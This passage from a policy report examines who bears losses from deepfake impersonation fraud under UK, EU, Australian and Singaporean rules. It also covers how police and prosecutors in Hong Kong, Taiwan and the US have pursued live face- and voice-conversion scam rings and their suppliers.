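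Frontier also estimated that comparable losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year, while firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims handling and compliance. The difference between these figures matches the net benefit that the Payment Systems Regulator reports:

£73 million − £56 million = £17 million

£73 million − £44 million = £29 million

This calculation attributes the whole fall in losses to the rule. If the rule caused less than about 60% of it, the costs would exceed the savings even at the lower cost estimate. Frontier's main evidence is that the firms with the highest fraud rates improved most. That pattern fits the rule's incentives, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period often do better in the next anyway.

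Some fraud may also have moved to international payments, which the rule excludes. Losses on these payments rose by £39 million a year. But the calculation does not put a value on the emotional harm avoided. Frontier estimates that about 29,600 fewer people a year suffer long-term effects.

### The EU's narrower refund

The Council, which represents the EU's governments, approved the Payment Services Regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before late 2028.

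It would give consumers a full refund when a fraudster poses as their own bank and uses a channel attributed to the bank, such as its phone number or email address. Customers would have to report the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank would then have 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal, and would have to prove any gross negligence by the customer.

Under the channel requirement, a fraudster who fakes the bank's number and speaks in his own voice is covered. One who uses live conversion to copy the voice of the customer's usual adviser, but calls from an unknown mobile, may not be, although his deception could be more convincing. A caller posing as a relative or a police officer is not covered at all.

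The regulation allows for how little evidence a call leaves. Its recitals give voice recordings as an example of evidence that a bank cannot reasonably expect a customer to have.

A different provision could help the company in case A. A bank must suspend a payment if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it doesn't, the payer does not bear the loss unless the payer acted fraudulently. This protection is not limited to consumers. But an unusual payment is not enough by itself, so the company would need other evidence, such as earlier reports about the recipient's account. The duty to contact the payer does not apply to instant transfers, for which a bank has ten seconds to notify the payer of a refusal. A fraudster could therefore avoid a call from the bank by asking for an instant transfer.

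Customers would also be able to set spending limits, and a remote request to raise one would take effect after four hours unless the customer had changed the delay. A live caller would then have to keep the victim deceived for hours instead of minutes. Banks would also check the recipient's name against the account for all credit transfers, but a caller posing as a manager can invent an explanation for a mismatch.

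Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and fails to remove it would be liable to banks that have refunded victims. Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026) describes this as a right to recover losses from hosting services that store illegal content. The right might cover a false advertisement that led the victim to call a fraudster, but the call itself, with its converted face or voice, leaves no stored content on which to base a claim.

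### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework makes banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms liable if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Most duties begin on 31 March 2027, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that penalties can reach A$50 million per contravention and that victims will be able to sue for damages.

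The framework protects individuals and small businesses. A scam has to involve deception that would cause loss or harm, so a victim does not have to prove that a caller used conversion software. HSF Kramer (2026) describes a government proposal to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically. For larger losses, companies that breached their duties would normally share the loss equally. If a small business lost A$90,000, and both its bank and its phone company had failed in their duties, each would pay A$45,000. If only the bank had failed, it would pay the full amount, and if neither had, the business would bear the loss.

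These details are still proposals, and the government was behind schedule on much of the work. In March 2026 the Treasury had identified 15 major delays, according to the national auditor, ANAO. Australia therefore has no results to compare with the UK's.

Singapore's framework is much narrower. The IMDA (2023), the communications regulator, proposed it with the central bank to share losses from unauthorised payments caused by phishing. Under the version that took effect in December 2024, a bank that has failed in its duties pays first, then a phone company that has failed in its own. If both have met their duties, the customer bears the loss. The phone companies' duties concern scam text messages.

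According to MariBank's *Shared Responsibility Framework*, Singapore's framework applies only if the fraudster impersonated a legitimate business or government body. It excludes authorised payments and phishing by non-digital means, Fintech News Singapore reports. It therefore does not cover a transfer that someone makes after being persuaded by a converted voice. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the central bank planned to review the framework, but his question concerned unauthorised payments, according to Mondo Visione's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026).

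### Who bears the loss in case A

The table compares the company in case A with an individual deceived in the same way by someone posing as a relative. Both victims are assumed to have ordered an ordinary domestic bank transfer.

| Law | Company in case A | Individual deceived by a false relative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK reimbursement rule | Company, unless it is very small | Both banks, up to £85,000 |
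| EU regulation, once it applies | Company, unless a bank ignored good reasons to suspect fraud | Customer, with the same exception |
| Australian framework, as proposed | Company, unless it is a small business and a regulated firm breached its duties | Firms that breached their duties, otherwise the customer; automatic refund below A$3,000 |
| Singapore framework | Company | Customer |

A business large enough to have a finance department will usually bear its own loss. The Council of the EU's text justifies treating businesses differently on the grounds that they are normally better able to assess and prevent fraud. A company can require a second approval for large payments and a call to the manager's known number, checks that are harder for a frightened relative to arrange. This reasoning is less persuasive for a business with 15 employees that is too large to be covered by the UK rule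 but has nobody to give a second approval.

### Should intermediaries pay?

The main argument for making banks refund victims is that banks can stop the money even when nobody can reliably identify the fake. The receiving bank knows who opened the account and can see money arriving from several strangers and leaving within minutes. In Frontier's interviews, payment firms described the prospect of paying refunds as a major reason for investing in fraud controls. Refund rules also place no direct burden on the honest users in cases B and D, because using conversion software does not create a refund claim.

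Critics argue that people who expect a refund will be less careful. The Payment Systems Regulator sees no sign of this, noting that firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care. But that figure depends on banks' decisions as much as customers' behaviour. Frontier found that one firm rejected over a quarter of cases on this ground, while others rejected none. The number of low-value scams also rose during 2025, perhaps because people took less care or because they began reporting losses they would once have ignored. The objection is weaker for live conversion, because even a careful person may trust a familiar face that answers their questions.

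Banks may also block legitimate payments to protect themselves. Frontier found that stronger controls had caused more delays and interruptions, but it found no clear evidence that people were using the UK's Faster Payments system less. These problems harm individuals, such as a buyer whose house deposit arrives late. Singapore goes further and lets police order banks to restrict the account of someone who is likely to send money to a scammer and won't be persuaded not to. This could protect a victim whom a live caller has coached to ignore the bank's warnings, but it also lets the state overrule a competent adult about their own money.

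A bank does not hear the call and a phone company cannot normally listen to it, so neither controls what the fraudster says. Frontier heard concerns that a rule aimed only at banks will become less effective if other companies have no similar incentive. Australia's equal split addresses this, but Galvin and Kiley note that victims will probably claim from their bank without helping it identify the other companies involved. An equal share could also be excessive for a phone company that carried one short call.

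A fairer rule would make call services liable only for failures within their control, such as leaving an account open after credible reports of impersonation or hiding that a caller is outside the company. They would not have to judge whether every face is real. A bank that had refunded a victim could recover part of the refund from a liable call service.

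## Investigating and prosecuting live impersonation

A bank can refund a customer without knowing who was on the call, but a conviction requires police to find the caller and prove what he did. In case A, police start after the money has moved, with an employee who saw what looked like her manager's face. She may not realise the face was false, and she probably has no recording. The fraudster may have worked from another country and used other people's accounts. Any of these problems can end the case, even if he clearly broke the law.

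### Complaints that don't mention a deepfake

Victims usually report missing money because that is what they notice. Hong Kong police have counted deepfake frauds separately since 2023 and had recorded three by the end of May 2024, according to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator. One was the Arup case. In another, a trading company lost nearly HK$4 million after a half-hour video call with a false finance chief, though police believed the fraudster had played altered footage. Police found the third through their own intelligence work and arrested nine people suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swap program to get HK$200,000 in online loans.

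The true number of cases was higher than the three the government counted. In October 2024 police broke up a ring that had been using converted faces on video calls. Its victims believed they were dating the women they saw. The ring had operated for more than a year, so it was already active when the government made its count.

Few investigators have time to look for face or voice conversion that nobody has reported. Hong Kong recorded 43,212 deception cases in 2025, or about 118 a day, with losses of HK$8.1 billion, according to the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. Police also do not always count the cases that involve conversion. When a legislator asked in July 2026 how many blackmail cases involved deepfakes, the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11* gave only the total for all blackmail, because AI is "not an independent category of crime". Classifying cases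 this way is sensible for charging people, but it leaves no way to tell how often criminals use the technology.

### Traces that remain after the call

Money is usually the best lead. A bank transfer points to a named account holder, often a money mule. Hong Kong police arrested 69 people in June 2026 over mule accounts and HK$200 million from cross-border fraud (Yu, 2026, *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud*). A former member of the city's fencing team received 41 months for his part in laundering HK$10.6 million, after ignoring signs that criminals were using his accounts (Chow, 2026, *Ex-Hong Kong fencer jailed 41 months*). Mules are relatively easy to convict, but they may never have met the person on the call. Cryptocurrency transfers are visible on a public ledger that shows addresses instead of names, so investigators often have to wait until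 someone cashes out through an exchange that checks identities.

The meeting service may hold account details, internet addresses and joining times. US law lets investigators require a provider to preserve its records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order. A foreign police force normally has to request them through its own government, which can take months. The internet address may also belong to a relay service that hides the user's location.

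Scammers can also call through phone numbers that someone else operates. Six Malaysian men in Hong Kong ran modem pools, devices that hold many SIM cards and place calls for someone elsewhere. They made more than 80,000 calls in ten days and took about HK$5.87 million from 43 people. Their chat records contained scam scripts and identity-card data. In July 2026 a judge jailed them for 40 to 53 months, noting that nothing showed they were the ringleaders, as 香港中通社's *6名馬來西亞人在香港電話詐騙被判囚40至53個月* (2026) reports.

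Seized computers can provide the most evidence about the conversion itself. A laptop may hold a photograph of the impersonated manager, a voice model trained on his speeches and the settings of a virtual camera. Those files could tie a suspect to the impersonation even if nobody recorded the call. Buying the software also leaves records, such as a payment and a conversation with the seller's support staff. But police usually get the laptop only after they have found its owner.

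### Whether the victim may record

A recording of the call would help investigators, but the law sometimes discourages people from making one. US federal law lets one participant record a call without telling the others, unless the purpose is criminal or otherwise wrongful. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. Its exception for gathering evidence covers crimes such as extortion and bribery, but not ordinary fraud.

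Courts may still admit illegal recordings as evidence. In *People v. Guzman* (2019), California's Supreme Court held that the state's rule excluding secret recordings no longer applies in criminal trials. An employee who secretly records a fraudster's call could therefore help convict the fraudster, although she might expose herself to a lawsuit. In Germany, secretly recording a private conversation is punishable by up to three years in prison, and courts weigh the competing interests before admitting the recording.

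A company can avoid most of this by announcing that it records every call about payments and asking anyone who objects to leave. The announcement may also deter some fraudsters. The recording would capture what the software leaves unchanged, such as the performer's room and choice of words. Investigators could also run several detectors on it without the time pressure of a live call.

### The Hong Kong rings

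In October 2024, police broke up a ring working from a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit in Hung Hom. They arrested 27 people and estimated that victims in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore had lost more than HK$360 million ($46 million). According to Lo, in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men*, this was the first local syndicate caught swapping faces on video calls.

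Members first sent AI-generated photographs of attractive women. If a man asked for a video call, software changed the operator's face and voice to match the woman in the photographs, police said in The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*. The operator then steered him towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. Live conversion let the ring pass the check that a suspicious person is most likely to request. But the photographs, weeks of messages and fake platform also contributed much to the fraud, so the $46 million cannot be attributed to live conversion alone.

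The ring hired digital media graduates as technical staff and ranked its most successful members on a board. The leader for the previous month had made $266,000, according to RTHK's *Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance* (2024). Police seized computers and more than 100 phones, and found that recruits received a training manual (Protos' *Hong Kong busts crypto scam that used AI deepfakes*). They arrested the 27 on suspicion of conspiracy to defraud and possessing offensive weapons. No verdict appears to have been published.

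A second ring, in Kowloon Bay, has a fuller court record. Police arrested 31 people and had charged 14 by early 2026, all with conspiracy to defraud and four also with money laundering. The Standard's *Police charge nine more in 34m deepfake crypto scam* reports that members used deepfakes on video calls only "in some cases". Prosecutors then asked for time to move the case to the District Court, according to The Witness. That court can impose up to seven years in prison for an offence, half the maximum for conspiracy to defraud.

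The local members kept 40% to 50% of the takings and the overseas groups that controlled the fake platforms took the rest. On losses of HK$34 million, the overseas share would be:

34 million × 50% = HK$17 million

34 million × 60% = HK$20.4 million

So even if every defendant is convicted, at least half of the money went to people whom Hong Kong police have not reached.

Conspiracy to defraud suits these cases because the offence is the dishonest agreement, so prosecutors don't have to prove which member used which face and when. The charge also covers much older methods. *Prosecutions Hong Kong 2025*, from Hong Kong's Department of Justice, describes its use against a man who sent fake payment messages from a mobile transmitter in a van.

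### A deepfake clause in Taiwan

Taiwan offers a useful comparison because its Criminal Code has had a synthetic-media clause since 2023. Ordinary fraud carries up to five years in prison. Article 339-4 raises the range to between one and seven years if one of four circumstances applies, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Code of the Republic of China* (2023):

- The offender poses as a government agency or official.
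- Three or more people commit the fraud.
- The offender spreads false information to the public through the internet or other media.
- The offender uses computer synthesis to make false images, sounds or electronic records of others.

On 2 September 2026 Taipei prosecutors indicted 57 people over a romance fraud that relied heavily on live voice conversion. The ring's engineer had allegedly built software that let members talk to victims by phone in the voices of women on its "public relations" team. Focus Taiwan's *57 indicted over NT$900 million voice-cloning romance scam* (2026) reports that those women also met victims in person. Victims who met them had even less reason to doubt the voice on the phone. Prosecutors allege more than 20,000 victims and at least NT$900 million ($28 million) in losses. They are seeking prison sentences of at least 25 years for the alleged leader and 18 for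 his wife.

The charges reported by 林 (2026), in *AI變聲助愛情詐騙逾9億 北檢起訴57人最重求刑25年以上*, concern group fraud over the internet and money laundering. Bhatia, in *A Taipei Fraud Ring Trained an AI on 22 of Its Own*, concludes that Taiwan's deepfake rule missed the ring because it concerns advertisements. That overlooks the fourth circumstance in Article 339-4, which covers synthetic sounds and seems to fit. Prosecutors simply had little to gain from it. In 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Justice announced that group fraud combining different methods would carry a penalty half as heavy again, so the maximum is:

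7 years × 1.5 = 10.5 years

Group fraud over the internet already reaches that figure, and leaders face five to 12 years. A later amendment ties sentences to the sum taken, with a minimum of seven years above NT$100 million, according to Taiwan News. Prosecutors want far longer terms, which are possible because Taiwanese courts can add up sentences for separate offences, up to 30 years.

Courts use the synthetic-media clause. In *臺灣新北地方法院刑事判決 113年度訴字第777號*, the New Taipei District Court sentenced a man to one year and four months for helping commit fraud with computer-made false records while posing as an official. The offence does not depend on a live call. The clause would matter most for someone like the fraudster in case A if he worked alone, because the other three circumstances would not apply to a private call from a false manager.

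### Disguised remote workers

American courts have handed down the clearest series of convictions connected with disguised job applicants. North Korean IT workers use stolen American identities to get remote jobs, and helpers in the United States keep the employers' laptops in their homes so the workers appear to be logging in from there.

| Defendant | Sentence | Part in the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
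| Kejia Wang | 108 months | Helped run laptop farms |
| Christina Chapman | 102 months | Kept laptops, installed remote-access software and completed identity forms |
| Zhenxing Wang | 92 months | Helped run laptop farms |
| Oleksandr Didenko | 60 months | Sold stolen identities to the workers |
| Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince | 18 months each | Ran separate laptop farms |

The Wangs' scheme used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies, according to the US Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The Washington Times (2026) reports that both men pleaded guilty to conspiracies to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and that Kejia Wang also pleaded guilty to one involving identity theft. Didenko admitted wire fraud conspiracy and aggravated identity theft, and agreed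 to forfeit more than $1.4 million (US Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*). Fortune (2025) reports that Chapman charged the workers $176,850 for her help. Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms* counts Knoot and Prince as the seventh and eighth laptop-farm operators jailed in 2026.

Conversion software played a supporting role. North Korean workers increasingly use voice changers to hide their accents in interviews, according to ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms*, but they use face swapping for still images, to put their photographs into stolen identity documents and make headshots for CVs. None of the convictions depended on proving that a face or voice had been changed during an interview, because the stolen names and the laptops were enough to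 convict.

The people in the table supplied identities, equipment and addresses. US prosecutors can't reach most of the workers who did the interviews. They indicted 14 North Koreans in December 2024, but cannot try them while they stay in countries that won't extradite them. Didenko was also abroad, but Poland arrested and extradited him.

### Raids on compounds and the people inside them

Distance is less of an obstacle when two police forces cooperate. In 2025, Taiwanese and Philippine authorities jointly arrested members of an alleged romance and charity scam ring in Cebu. The Philippines deported them in January 2026, and by May prosecutors had indicted them and recommended sentences of ten to more than 20 years for 16 of them (Taipei Times, 2026). Taiwan's courts can hear such cases because a 2016 amendment extended the Criminal Code to aggravated fraud committed abroad. Even so, the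 indictments came about two years after the ring allegedly began in April 2024.

The large compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand are much harder to police because armed groups control much of the area. A crackdown in February 2025 released about 7,000 people, and that October Myanmar's army said it had detained more than 2,000 at KK Park, one of the best-known sites. Raids on that scale interrupt the compounds' operations, but convicting someone for a particular call requires matching a device to the person who used it, which is difficult when thousands of people leave within days.

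Recruiters lure many scam farm workers with promises of well-paid jobs, and guards then hold them and force them to run scams. The person using a false face on a call may therefore be a victim of trafficking. Between 2023 and January 2025, Hong Kong authorities received 28 reports of residents held in South-East Asia, nine of whom had yet to return (*Govt follows up on scam farm cases* (2025)).

Hong Kong has prosecuted recruiters, but with a charge that fits poorly. A beautician received four years after selling two friends to KK Park for $54,000. The judge said the fraud allegation did not capture the central conduct, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Beautician Receives Four-Year Sentence in Myanmar Trafficking Case*. In August 2026, another man lost an appeal to reduce his 56-month sentence for luring five people to compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar, Caixin's *港男诱骗5人到诈骗园区 上诉庭驳回减刑维持判囚56个月*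 (2026) reports. Hong Kong has no general offence of trafficking people for forced labour, so the legal problem here lies in trafficking law rather than in the wording of any deepfake law.

Coercion also happens outside border compounds. Taipei prosecutors allege that the voice-conversion ring's leaders punished members who missed targets with electric shocks and sexual violence. Courts have to distinguish people who were forced to make calls from those who merely regret taking the job. The six Malaysians said they had not known what the work would be, but the judge found that they should have realised once they were doing it.

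### Suppliers, sanctions and closed channels

Police can also pursue the businesses that equip the callers. A Chinese court convicted a student who bought a service for turning still photographs into moving faces that passed a bank payment platform's checks, then advertised it to fraud gangs. The gangs sent him victims' details and he made the videos, according to 羊城晚报's *大学生用AI人脸伪造视频盗刷超5万元 被判刑* (2026). The thefts totaled just over 50,000 yuan (about $7,000). He was easy to prosecute because he took orders from the gangs and worked on individual thefts, which a developer who only publishes code does not do.

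Larger sellers use "guarantee" marketplaces on Telegram, which hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers. These marketplaces offer stolen data, money laundering and software for face swaps and voice cloning on video calls, according to The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026). The analysis company Chainalysis estimated that scam technology vendors received at least $375.9 million in cryptocurrency in 2024, and reported that AI vendors' revenue grew 1,900% a year from 2021 to 2024. Taken literally, that is a twentyfold rise each year, or 8,000-fold over three years, so revenue in 2021 must have been close to zero.

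Huione Guarantee was the largest of these markets, with more than 900,000 users and at least $24 billion in sales since 2021, Lawfare reports. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to cut its parent company off from American banks, and Telegram closed thousands of its channels. The analysis company Elliptic found that payments to Huione then fell almost to zero, but its rival Tudou more than doubled its users and matched Huione's earlier volume in less than six weeks (CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*). Huione owned 30% of Tudou, and RUSI, a British security think tank, calls the closure "closer to a rebranding".

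Tudou handled another $14.6 billion over roughly eight months, about $1.8 billion a month, before closing in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police. Huione had taken more than $4 billion in the last quarter of 2024, or at least $1.3 billion a month, so the trade had probably not shrunk. Elliptic's Tom Robinson told The Hacker News that another market, Xinbi, had recovered and grown after Telegram acted against it.

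Sanctions against owners have gone further. In October 2025 the US and UK sanctioned Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that they accuse of running scam compounds. American authorities also moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin, which would be harder to replace than a Telegram channel. The group has denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested its chairman, Chen Zhi, and sent him to China in January 2026. Taipei prosecutors have since indicted him, 61 other people and 13 companies, alleging that the group moved T$10.8 billion ($339 million) into Taiwan, according to DW.

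Domain seizures are closer to channel closures, because operators can register another address for a few dollars. In December 2025 the US Justice Department seized a fake investment site used by a compound in Myanmar. The site's address was only about a month old, and the FBI had already identified several victims.

None of these measurements isolates conversion software. Closing a market probably does more to cut off fraudsters' technical support and convenient payment than their access to the software, because free programs such as Deep-Live-Cam exist.

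### Whether the law or its reach is the limit

The table compares the main charges with what an offence aimed at deepfakes would have contributed.

| Case | Charges or suspected offences | What a deepfake offence would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong Kong rings | Conspiracy to defraud; money laundering for some | Recognition of the method, but also a need to prove it |
| Taipei voice ring | Group internet fraud and money laundering | Nothing to the maximum under Article 339-4 |
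| Helpers of North Korean workers | Wire fraud, identity theft or money laundering conspiracies | Very little, because they did not give the false interviews |
| Lone caller like the fraudster in case A, under Taiwanese law | Ordinary fraud, up to five years | A range of one to seven years |

Existing offences were available in each prosecuted case, but investigators struggled with victims who didn't know what they had seen, partners abroad and accounts in other people's names. Fraud enforcement therefore appears to be limited mainly by the capacity to find and reach offenders.

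Evidence from prosecutions is biased because it leaves out conduct that no offence covers. The person who impersonated a Ukrainian minister in a call to Senator Cardin asked for no money, and might not have been charged even if found. The law may also fail to cover people who supply the tools. In January 2026 Hong Kong's Law Reform Commission proposed an offence of supplying or possessing tools for crimes such as hacking, but it would not cover tools for fraud. A sub-committee is now studying frauds that computers make easier, and may consider deepfakes.

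In a case like A, though, prosecutors could charge a new offence only after the police had identified the caller. Faster cross-border requests for bank and meeting records would help the police do that, and would work equally well against a fraudster who used his own face.
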